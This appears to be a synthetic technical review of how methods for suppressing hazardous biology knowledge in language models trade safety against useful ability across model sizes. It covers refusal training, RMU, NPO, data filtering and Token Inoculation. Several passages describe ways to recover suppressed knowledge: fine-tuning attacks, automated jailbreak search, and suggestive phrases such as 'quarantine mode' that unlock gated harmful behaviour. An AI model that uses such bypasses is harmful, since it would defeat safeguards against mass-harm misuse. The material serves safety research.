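# How the trade-off between suppressing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful ability changes with language model size

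## Hazardous knowledge, the ways to suppress it, and what model size means

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from a very large body of text, including much of the scientific literature. A model that has learned enough biology to tutor a student may also hold hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could materially help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers try to suppress this knowledge by making the model less able or less willing to supply it, but in practice some harmless knowledge is lost too. Researchers test most suppression methods on models far smaller than the ones people use. It therefore matters whether that loss grows or shrinks as models get larger, and whether the method that works best at one size also works best at another.

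### Why virology is the hard case

Someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon need much of the same virology. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) say the two bodies of knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They gave hazardous-biology questions and ordinary virology exam questions to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, and recorded their activations (the numbers that pass between layers) just before they answered. On a two-dimensional map of those activations, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The map keeps only two dimensions out of 5,120, and the questions may separate better in the rest. Still, any method that acts on the whole hazardous region will also affect a lot of ordinary virology.

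Researchers call the knowledge they want to suppress the target domain, or often the forget domain. The retained domain is everything that should survive. The part of it closest to the target is the adjacent domain, such as general virology when the target is weapons-relevant virology. Removal usually damages the adjacent domain most. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether shared internal structure causes the damage. They trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, varying how much internal structure biology shared with other subjects, and then tried to remove the biology. When the models had forgotten biology equally, those with the least sharing lost about a quarter as much retained ability as the model with the most under two of the three removal methods, but only slightly less under the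 third. The training procedure may have changed the models in other ways, but the researchers held the data and removal methods fixed, which earlier work had not done.

The usual test of the target domain is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled its 1,273 four-option questions on topics such as dual-use virology, reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from their genetic sequence) and the history of bioweapons. Guessing scores 25%. The questions deliberately avoid the most hazardous knowledge and cover its precursors, neighbours and components instead, and the team dropped any question its experts judged sensitive. As a check, it kept 122 of the dropped biology questions private and found that one model scored about the same on them as on the public set, both before and after suppression.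 A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Most researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, for the retained domain. Its virology questions serve as the adjacent domain. Its biology questions are slightly less related to the hazardous knowledge, and its humanities and social-science questions are less related still. Researchers still pair MMLU with WMDP. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluates a new suppression method on WMDP and on the MMLU subjects closest to it.

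### How the methods work

Refusal training leaves the knowledge where it is. The developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small, chosen dataset) with hazardous questions paired with polite refusals. A common variant is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Each training example holds a question $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. With $\pi_\theta$ for the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under a frozen copy, $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\beta$ for a constant, training minimizes

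$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For suppression, the preferred response is a refusal. Refusal training can fail because the model learns to refuse anything that looks like virology, or because an attacker finds a prompt that gets past the refusal to the intact knowledge. When the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B refused a hazardous question, Li and colleagues used an automated search to find such a prompt in fewer than 50 steps.

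Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself by changing the weights of a trained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if its developer had retrained it from scratch without the target data. Retraining a large model this way is too expensive, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result without it.

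The crudest shortcut is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the target text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a token grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied it to a model that had memorized biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

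Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, is DPO with only the rejected response left in. Writing $r$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ on target text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable, which weakens further updates on that text.

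Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, ignores the model's output and works on its activations. It matters more than the others here because almost every later comparison uses it as the method to beat. Li and colleagues, who devised it, start with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that they update. They choose a layer $\ell$ and write $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the two copies' activations there on token $t$. They also draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which stays the same throughout. The first part of the loss applies to a target text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens:

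$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2\right]$$

Minimizing it drags the activations on every target token towards the same meaningless point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The constant $c$ sets how far out that point lies, and the team's experiments suggested that later layers struggle to process activations of unusually large size. The second part applies to a harmless text $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens and holds the updated copy close to the frozen one:

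$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2\right]$$

The full loss adds the two with a weight $\alpha$ on the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Only layer $\ell$ and the two before it change, which makes RMU cheap to run even on big models.

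On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. There were larger drops in related subjects. College biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2%, and virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the score expected from guessing. The retain loss did little to protect virology because the harmless text came from general Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers to use as the harmless text, but RMU worked better when that text was very different from the target text. With similar text, the retain loss risked restoring the knowledge that the forget loss was removing.

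RMU also needs tuning for each model. The team settled on $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, and on $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for Yi-34B. A comparison of RMU at two model sizes therefore depends partly on how well it was tuned for each.

Data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. A classifier scores the pretraining text (the general text from which the model first learns) for target content, and the developer drops anything above a threshold. Developers can filter whole documents or single tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) test two ways to filter tokens. In the first, the model still reads the target tokens as context but gets no training signal for predicting them. In the second, a placeholder replaces them.

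How well filtering works depends on the accuracy of its classifier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues that catches 98% of the target documents with a precision of 44%. More than half of what it flags is therefore harmless, and using it removes over 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through.

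Knowledge localization is meant to reduce the effect of classifier errors. Before training, Shilov and colleagues reserve a small set of parameters for the target domain. In their Wikipedia model, these are one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every layer. Text labeled as target updates only the reserved parameters. For some of the text labeled harmless, training switches the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the target knowledge. The hope is that knowledge from hazardous text the classifier missed will also be stored in the reserved parameters, since the network already handles such material there.

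Two newer methods combine these ideas. DETER (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered data with gradient ascent on target text. Token Inoculation, proposed by Lee and colleagues, trains the model to give hazardous answers only after a special token that is absent in normal use, and to refuse otherwise.

### What changes when a model gets larger

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the adjustable weights that training sets. Parameters are seldom the only thing that grows, though. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. They modelled the final loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

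$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the team fitted to its results. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, reducing one of these two terms increases the other. As computation increases, the best split grows parameters and text at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. The team checked this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which used the same amount of computation but had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the text.

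Several suppression experiments follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, so their larger models also train on more text. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model has 113 million parameters and their largest has 1.03 billion. Under this rule, the first trains on about 2.3 billion tokens and the second on about 20.6 billion, so the larger model has nine times the parameters, nine times the text and roughly 80 times the computation. If 5% of the corpus is strongly about the target domain, the small model trains on about 110 million such tokens without filtering, and the large one on about a billion. At the larger size there is therefore more knowledge to suppress, and the unmodified model used for comparison has also learned more.

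*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers who release models for general use deliberately train small models on far more than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. Larger models in a family trained this way still tend to contain more knowledge. In the Qwen2.5 models that Lee and colleagues used, WMDP-Bio accuracy before any suppression was 64.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, 73.8% at 7 billion and 79.2% at 14 billion.

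A trend with model size usually reflects parameter count, amount of training text and knowledge together. Separating their effects would require a grid of models that vary one factor while holding another fixed. Even a grid could not hold knowledge constant, because a larger model generally learns more from the same text. The combined trend may be what a developer needs when deciding whether to trust a method on the next, larger model. However, it does little to explain why the trend exists, and it may be misleading for a small model trained for unusually long.

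### Why researchers study medicine instead of weapons

Filtering, localization and DETER all require training a model from scratch, which is expensive to do at several sizes. Most experiments with these methods therefore use models below 2 billion parameters, which have learned too little about the real hazard for anyone to measure its removal. If an unmodified model scores 26% on a four-option test, even perfect suppression can lower its score by only about one point, to the 25% expected from guessing. Shilov and colleagues say that their models, the largest of which has 254 million parameters, are too small for meaningful results on WMDP.

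Researchers therefore try to remove harmless knowledge that small models do learn. Rathi and Radford remove medicine and try to keep biology, and Glarou and Jaggi follow them. Shilov and colleagues remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, and biology from one trained on Wikipedia. Even medicine is hard for models this small to learn. Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests unless they were trained on an education-heavy selection of web text, and their smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice exams. For small models, these teams mostly measure how well the model predicts medical text or how much probability it gives to the correct answer, since both can show changes that exam accuracy misses.

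Using a stand-in for hazardous knowledge makes the experiment possible, but the results may not apply to the real hazard. Medicine is a huge, well-documented field, whereas weapons-relevant virology has a small specialist literature. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia training text, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably a larger share than a real hazard would make up. Glarou and Jaggi also warn that their trends may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues could use WMDP-Bio itself at 1.5 billion parameters, a smaller size than Rathi and Radford's largest, because they started with trained models that already scored far above chance.

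## How the balance is scored, and how the scores themselves shift with size

Suppression experiments measure both how much of the target domain a model has lost and how much of everything else it has kept. To compare methods or model sizes, researchers usually combine or rescale these results into a score. Several common scores would change with model size even if a method worked equally well at every size.

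### Scores from exam questions

Lee and colleagues work with models that can already sit a multiple-choice exam. They score the balance with SU-F1, short for safety-utility F1. Let $W$ be accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $X$ accuracy on the virology questions in MMLU, for the suppressed model ($m$) and the unmodified one (base). Then

$$S = 1 - \frac{W_m}{W_{\text{base}}}, \qquad U = \frac{X_m}{X_{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{SU-F1} = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

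Suppose a model scores 80% on the hazardous questions and 50% on virology, and suppression lowers these scores to 20% and 40%. Safety $S$ is then .75, utility $U$ is .80, and SU-F1, their harmonic mean, is about .77. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A model that refuses every question has a utility of zero, so its SU-F1 is also zero, no matter how high its safety score.

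The formula gives the same result if safety and utility swap values, although a developer worried about a pandemic would care which was higher. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this. A partial version of their method left hazardous accuracy at 36.9% and kept nearly all the virology ability, yet it scored about the same as plain refusal training, which removed almost all the hazardous answers and about half the virology ability. The utility term is also noisy because the virology subset has only 166 questions. For Qwen2.5-14B, one more or one fewer correct answer changes utility by about .01.

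Guessing is a more serious problem for comparisons across sizes, because even a model that has forgotten the whole target domain still scores 25% by guessing. The table, calculated for this report, applies the SU-F1 formula to the accuracies that Lee and colleagues give for the unmodified Qwen2.5 models. It assumes that each model has forgotten the target domain completely and kept all its knowledge of virology.

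| Model size | Unmodified WMDP-Bio accuracy | Safety after perfect forgetting | SU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.6% | .613 | .760 |
| 7 billion | 73.8% | .661 | .796 |
| 14 billion | 79.2% | .684 | .813 |

Perfect forgetting scores higher in the larger model only because that model started further above 25%. So an unlearning method whose SU-F1 rises by 0.05 between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters may not have improved.

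This limit doesn't apply to refusal. In the main test the model writes a short reply and a refusal earns no credit, so a model that refuses every hazardous question scores 0%, which gives a safety of 1 at any size. Token Inoculation's 17.9% at 14 billion parameters is below the 25% expected from guessing. If both keep all their virology knowledge, perfect refusal beats perfect forgetting by .24 at 1.5 billion parameters and by .19 at 14 billion, so the scoring favors refusal, but less as models grow. Broken models can also fall below 25%, because the scoring looks for a letter from A to D near the start of the reply and gibberish may not contain one. Gradient ascent with a high learning rate scored zero on both the hazardous and the virology questions.

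Guessing also raises the utility term. Unmodified Qwen2.5-14B gets 53.6% of the virology questions right, so a model that guesses on them still has a utility of .47. If it also guesses on the hazardous questions, its SU-F1 is about .55, slightly above the average scores of DPO (.54) and NPO (.51) at this size. A score around .5 is therefore not evidence of a useful balance.

One remedy is to measure both accuracies from the guessing level. For safety, the corrected version would be

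$$S' = \frac{W_{\text{base}} - W_m}{W_{\text{base}} - 25\%}$$

with any value above 1 counted as 1. Perfect forgetting and perfect refusal would then score the same at every size. Another is to remove the answer options and let the model answer in its own words, as Lee and colleagues do in a second test. Lucky guesses become rare, but another language model has to grade the answers.

SU-F1 cannot tell a refusal from a wrong answer. For that, Lee and colleagues use refusal selectivity:

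$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on MMLU questions}}{\text{refusal rate on WMDP questions}}$$

A model that refuses 80% of the hazardous questions and 20% of the harmless ones has a selectivity of .75. The value is 0 if it refuses both at the same rate and 1 if it refuses only hazardous questions. The formula doesn't use accuracy, so it has no guessing floor that could change with model size. But selectivity doesn't reflect how often a model refuses overall, so one that refuses 4% of hazardous questions and 1% of harmless ones also gets .75. In the test without answer options, RMU refused 0.4% of the hazardous questions and none of the virology ones, giving it a selectivity of 1. The measure therefore makes sense only for models that refuse regularly. In one experiment that used it, Lee and colleagues kept only runs that refused more than 10% of the hazardous questions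 and fewer than half of the virology ones.

### Scores from loss

Small models that cannot pass exams can still be scored by their loss on target text. But a raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, because the same improvement takes far more computation late in training than early on. Several teams therefore convert a loss into the amount of training an unmodified model would need to reach it.

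Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, do this for models with removable modules for specialist knowledge. They record the unmodified model's loss on a domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve to it, where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Reading the curve backwards turns any loss $\ell$ into a number of steps, $L^{-1}(\ell)$. The compute ratio is then

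$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_m)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

Suppose the unmodified model trains for 10,000 steps. If the suppressed model finishes with a virology loss that the unmodified model reached at step 2,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.2. If its loss on general text matches the unmodified model's at step 9,500, its ratio there is 0.95. A developer wants a ratio near 0 on the target domain and at least 1 on everything else. Ratios above 1 are possible because the fitted curve has no lower limit, so a loss lower than the unmodified model's final loss still corresponds to a finite number of steps.

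Rathi and Radford use a close relative, the effective-compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$ reaches a loss that an unfiltered model reaches with only $C_b$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

Their appendix inverts the fraction, but their reported figures use this version. A filtered model trained with $10^{20}$ operations has a slowdown of 100 if it predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with $10^{18}$.

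This may not equal a compute ratio of .01, because the two studies use different baselines. Roland and colleagues compare the suppressed model with earlier stages of an unmodified model of the same size. Rathi and Radford compare it with a series of smaller models that each completed their training. Training a large model partway and training a small one to completion can give different losses for the same amount of computation.

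Both measures can also show a trend with size when the gap in loss stays the same. In a hypothetical case, the unmodified loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. It is 4.0 for a small model and 3.0 for a large one, and suppression adds 0.3 to each. The slowdown is $(4.3/4.0)^{20}$, or about 4.2, for the small model and $(3.3/3.0)^{20}$, or about 6.7, for the large one. The large model loses more training progress even though suppression raises both losses by the same amount.

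The compute ratio also has something like a guessing floor. A model that has never seen a virology paper still learns English and some general science, which helps it predict virology text. Roland and colleagues suspect that this general learning accounts for most of a small model's progress on any subject, and that subject-specific knowledge accounts for a growing share in larger models. If so, even perfect removal would leave a small model with a fairly high compute ratio and a large model with a lower one. Unlike the drift in SU-F1, this difference would partly reflect a real change.

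Interpreting very large slowdowns calls for extra caution. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest took nearly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. Estimating a slowdown larger than that, such as the 7,000-fold one they report for token filtering, seems to require extending the unfiltered curve below its smallest model.

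### Recovery cost and the choice of denominator

The measures so far describe a model as its developer leaves it. If the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model on target text and try to bring the knowledge back. Recovery cost is the amount of such fine-tuning needed to reach the unmodified model's loss on held-out target text:

$$T_m = \min\{\,T : \ell_m(T) \le \ell_{\text{base}}\,\}$$

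Here $\ell_m(T)$ is the suppressed model's loss after fine-tuning on $T$ tokens. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, try several learning rates for the attacker and keep the one that reaches the target loss fastest. The result is still only an upper limit on the fine-tuning required, because a better attack might need less.

The loss an attacker has to reach also falls as models grow, because a larger unmodified model predicts medical text better. A model can reach that loss without recovering all of its ability. When Glarou and Jaggi's models first matched the unfiltered loss on medical papers, even those with filtering alone were still worse at predicting the correct answers to medical questions.

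Researchers report $T_m$ in at least three ways: as a number of tokens, as a multiple of what a rival method costs at the same size ($T_m/T_{\text{rival}}$), and as a share of the tokens used in pretraining ($T_m/D$). The share of tokens equals the share of computation, because fine-tuning and pretraining cost about the same per token in the same model. These versions can give opposite trends, as in this invented example:

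| | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion | 10 times as many |
| Recovery cost of method | 0.4 million tokens | 0.8 million tokens | doubles |
| Recovery cost of rival | 0.1 million tokens | 0.4 million tokens | quadruples |
| Method as multiple of rival | 4 | 2 | halves |
| Method as share of pretraining | 0.02% | 0.004% | falls to a fifth |

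Undoing the method takes twice as many tokens in the larger model, so by token count it is twice as robust. Each token also takes ten times the computation, so the attack requires twenty times as much computation overall. However, the method's lead over the rival has halved, and it is five times easier to undo when the attack is measured as a share of pretraining.

The right measure depends on what the reader wants to know. The token count matters most when target text is scarce, which is plausible for weapons-relevant virology because the specialist literature does not grow when someone trains a bigger model. The multiple helps a developer choose between two methods at a given size. The share matters for an attacker who has the resources either to repair the suppressed model or to train a new one, because it shows how much less training the repair takes.

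Two published results can appear to show opposite effects of model size because they emphasize different measures. Rathi and Radford plot the training needed to recover suppressed knowledge as a share of pretraining, and find that this share falls as models grow, for every method they test. Glarou and Jaggi emphasize tokens and multiples. For DETER, the number of tokens needed for recovery rises more than fivefold between their smallest and largest models, but it falls by about two-fifths as a share of pretraining.

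Multiples are also sensitive to small changes when the rival method can be undone in a few steps. The attacker in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments processes 40,960 tokens per step, and at the largest size the model with filtering alone recovers after about 100,000 tokens, or between two and three steps. If that model took one more step to recover, DETER's multiple would fall by more than a quarter.

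Some teams instead fix the attacker's budget and measure how much ability comes back. Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model on about half a million tokens from the target domain and then recalculate the compute ratio. The models' original training sets range from about 2.4 million virology tokens at 50 million parameters to about 250 million at 5 billion. The same attack therefore uses the equivalent of more than a fifth of that text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinking share helps explain why larger models appear to recover less.

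### What a fair comparison across sizes needs

Even with a suitable score, a trend can come from how experimenters set up the methods. Both the new method and the one it is compared with need retuning at each size. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU settings for all their models. Glarou and Jaggi searched again at each size, and the weight they chose for RMU's retain loss fell from 125 at 113 million parameters to 1 at 1.03 billion. They also scaled the length of the random vector to the typical size of the model's activations, since a vector of the same length has a stronger effect in some models than in others. Rathi and Radford's fixed settings may therefore have made RMU look worse as their models grew.

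Retuning also has to cover less obvious choices. Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter modular model retained performance unexpectedly well. They traced this to a change, made only at that size, in how they combined updates from small batches of text. When they tested the same change at 200 million parameters, it raised the compute ratio on retained specialist knowledge from .75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on the target domain almost unchanged. Without this test, the result at 5 billion would have looked like an effect of size.

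Comparisons of suppression should also use methods with similar retained performance, because almost any method can suppress more by damaging more. Glarou and Jaggi roughly match their methods by loss on general text, but let RMU do somewhat more damage than DETER, which favours RMU. Methods that match on general text may still differ in the adjacent domain. At 113 million parameters, DETER and token filtering both raised general loss by 0.02, but DETER raised the loss on biology answers by 1.01 and token filtering by 0.80.

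A shared starting model matters because RMU applied to a filtered model is a different baseline from RMU applied to an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi use the filtered version, so their RMU results include any protection that filtering already gave. Lee and colleagues start every method from the same trained model at each size. Methods that act during pretraining cannot share a trained starting point, so the closest equivalent is to use the same architecture, data source and amount of computation. Roland and colleagues train their modular models for slightly less time to offset the computation added by the extra parameters.

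Experiments need several seeds because chance can greatly affect the scores. A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data. Over three seeds at 14 billion parameters, plain refusal training had an average SU-F1 of .42 with a standard deviation of .35, so a single run could have made the method look excellent or useless. It also matters which stage researchers repeat. Glarou and Jaggi repeat the attack three times but pretrain each model only once, so their error bars leave out chance variation in pretraining. Roland and colleagues pretrain three times at most sizes but only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters, the sizes that matter most for predicting results in still larger models.

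Finally, a fair comparison needs the whole safety-utility frontier, which is the best utility a method reaches at each level of suppression. Suppose method A keeps 95% of utility when it removes half the target knowledge and 70% when it removes nine-tenths, while method B keeps 90% and 80%. A is better for light suppression and B for heavy suppression, so an experimenter who compares them at only one point can make either look better. If that point differs between model sizes, the method that scores better can change with size even though neither frontier has changed.

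Choosing the best-scoring point biases the comparison toward methods with more attempts, because each attempt is another chance at a lucky result. Lee and colleagues keep the configuration with the highest SU-F1. On the Qwen models they tried four learning rates for Token Inoculation and six strengths for RMU, while the grid for NPO has 24 combinations, so this bias should work against Token Inoculation, their own method. They plot all configurations only at 14 billion parameters, so their comparison across sizes relies on one chosen configuration per method at each size. Glarou and Jaggi trace DETER's frontier at 113, 224 and 521 million parameters, but have only one point at 1.03 billion.

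## Refusal, unlearning and Token Inoculation compared from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

Refusal training and unlearning both tend to damage a model's knowledge of ordinary virology, because it overlaps with the hazardous knowledge they target. Lee and colleagues, at the Korean internet company NAVER, released Token Inoculation in July 2026 to avoid this problem. Their model keeps the hazardous knowledge but outputs it only after a special token. They compared the method with plain refusal training, RMU, DPO and NPO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and then on two models from other families, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B.

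### How Token Inoculation works

The idea comes from a technique for limiting the unwanted traits a model picks up in fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of an unwanted trait while instructing them in the prompt to show it. When the instruction was removed, the models showed the trait much less. In one toy case, a model trained only on capitalized Spanish learned to write in capitals but still wrote in English. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training changes the model's default behavior less.

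The weakness of an instruction in plain English is that any user can type it. Token Inoculation replaces the instruction with a new token that only the company running the model can supply, and ties that token to a body of knowledge instead of a habit.

The first step is to decide which sentences count as hazardous. Lee and colleagues start with the biology papers that accompany WMDP and sort sentences using two lists of keywords. One list covers laboratory manipulation, with terms such as "plasmid", "CRISPR" and "gain-of-function". The other covers clinical medicine and public health, with terms such as "patient", "cohort" and "mortality". They sample 1,000 sentences from each group, leaving out any that match both lists, and use a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector. With $\mathbf{m}$ for the average vector of the manipulation sentences and $\mathbf{c}$ for that of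 the clinical ones, the hazard direction is

$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{c}}{\|\mathbf{m} - \mathbf{c}\|}$$

A sentence's hazard score is the similarity between its vector and $\mathbf{h}$. The special token goes in front of every sentence that scores above a threshold. The main experiments use a threshold of 0.15, which marks 40.5% of the sentences in these papers.

This method takes little compute, but it puts the token in some odd places. In a paper about treating multiple sclerosis with immune cells, it puts the token before a sentence describing an engineered viral vector. The marking is meant to catch that sort of technique, but here it is part of a therapy. The method also puts the token before a conflict-of-interest statement about a patent.

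The second step, continued pretraining, is meant to associate the token with hazardous biology. Each already trained model continues learning to predict text, training once on 5,000 of the marked papers and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. Documents are cut off at 2,048 tokens, so the corpus contains at most about 31 million tokens, far fewer than the models' original training data.

Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the special token is present and refuse them when it is absent. Lee and colleagues had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the hazardous papers. In 2,000 examples, the token comes first and the correct answer follows. Another 500 examples repeat some of these questions without the token, and the reply is a refusal. A further 7,089 examples of ordinary conversation, common-sense questions and school-level science are included to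 preserve general ability. The model therefore sees four hazardous answers for every refusal. Lee and colleagues argue that these answers help it refuse more precisely, and they test this in a separate experiment by varying how many of the answers are correct.

In normal use the token never appears, and the model should refuse hazardous questions. To see what the token does inside the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the team read off the scores of possible next words near the model's last layer. Adding the token lowered the scores of "Sorry" and "Cannot" by 5.5 and 4.7 and raised that of "virus" by 2.5. These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities, so a drop of 5.5 cuts a word's odds by a factor of more than 200. The token also shifted the model's activations 18% more on hazardous questions than on general MMLU questions, compared with 6% more in a version that skipped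 the marking during continued pretraining.

### Who holds the token

All of this holds only if outsiders never have the weights. The knowledge is still in the model, and someone running their own copy could get at it by placing the token at the start of the reply. Token Inoculation therefore suits companies that serve a model over the internet, but is a poor fit for models that anyone can download.

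A company that controls the token could serve trusted biologists and the public from one model. Lee and colleagues tested this on a chat version of Qwen2.5-14B. When the provider placed the token at the start of the reply, the model got 80.4% of WMDP-Bio questions right, about the same as the unmodified model's 79.2%. Without the token, it got 10.5% right and refused 86.0%. When a user put the token in the question instead, the model refused 88.8%. The team then removed the token from the vocabulary used to read text, so that if a user typed it, the model received five ordinary fragments instead. With this change, the model refused 97.3% of the hazardous questions.

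The last of these tests, typing fragments of the token, is informative because a similar attempt worked in a related experiment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also hides behaviour behind a new token, though the behaviour is reckless advice and similar traits, not hazardous knowledge. In one of its control conditions, the new token began as a copy of an ordinary word and received no training of its own, and users could bring the behaviour back by typing something that looked like the token. Token Inoculation's token also starts from existing tokens, as an average of them, but typing its fragments only made the model refuse more.

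Suggestive wording is a different kind of attack. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs in a context named by a new "quarantine" token. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice in that context. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice on 21% of test questions. Telling it in plain words that it was "in quarantine mode" raised this to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. Lee and colleagues tried no comparable hints, such as telling the model that it is talking to an authorized biosecurity expert. They acknowledge that they tested only simple insertions of the token, and that the method needs testing against tougher attacks before anyone treats it as a robust security mechanism.

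Deleting the token before releasing the weights may not make the method safe for open models. Africa and Holmes deleted their token, then gave an attacker the weights and an automated search for prompts. On one of their three models, the search restored the bad behaviour nearly as much as it did when the hidden label was ordinary English. On another it restored about half as much, and on the third it failed. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it, which is also true of Token Inoculation by design.

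### How much of the biology to mark

The marking threshold controls how broadly the model refuses. Lee and colleagues varied it on Qwen2.5-14B, which scores 79.2% on WMDP-Bio and 53.6% on MMLU's virology questions when unmodified. At a threshold of −0.10, 86% of sentences are marked with the token, so the model associates it with biology in general. WMDP-Bio accuracy falls to 4.1%, but virology accuracy also falls, to 24.3%. At 0.25, only 25% of sentences are marked, and WMDP-Bio accuracy falls only to 40.7%. They chose 0.15, which gives 17.9% on WMDP-Bio and 48.2% on virology.

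A company that cares mostly about the hazard might accept the loss in virology to get 4.1%. On SU-F1, which weighs safety and utility equally, the middle setting scores higher, by about .83 to .61. Changing the threshold can therefore make the same method produce a cautious model or a permissive one.

The threshold may also affect the comparison across sizes, because the team picked it using the 14-billion-parameter model and lists only the fine-tuning learning rate as tuned at each size. The same learning rate worked best at all three Qwen sizes. If a smaller model needed wider or narrower marking to form the association, Token Inoculation would look worse at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters than it would with a threshold tuned for those sizes.

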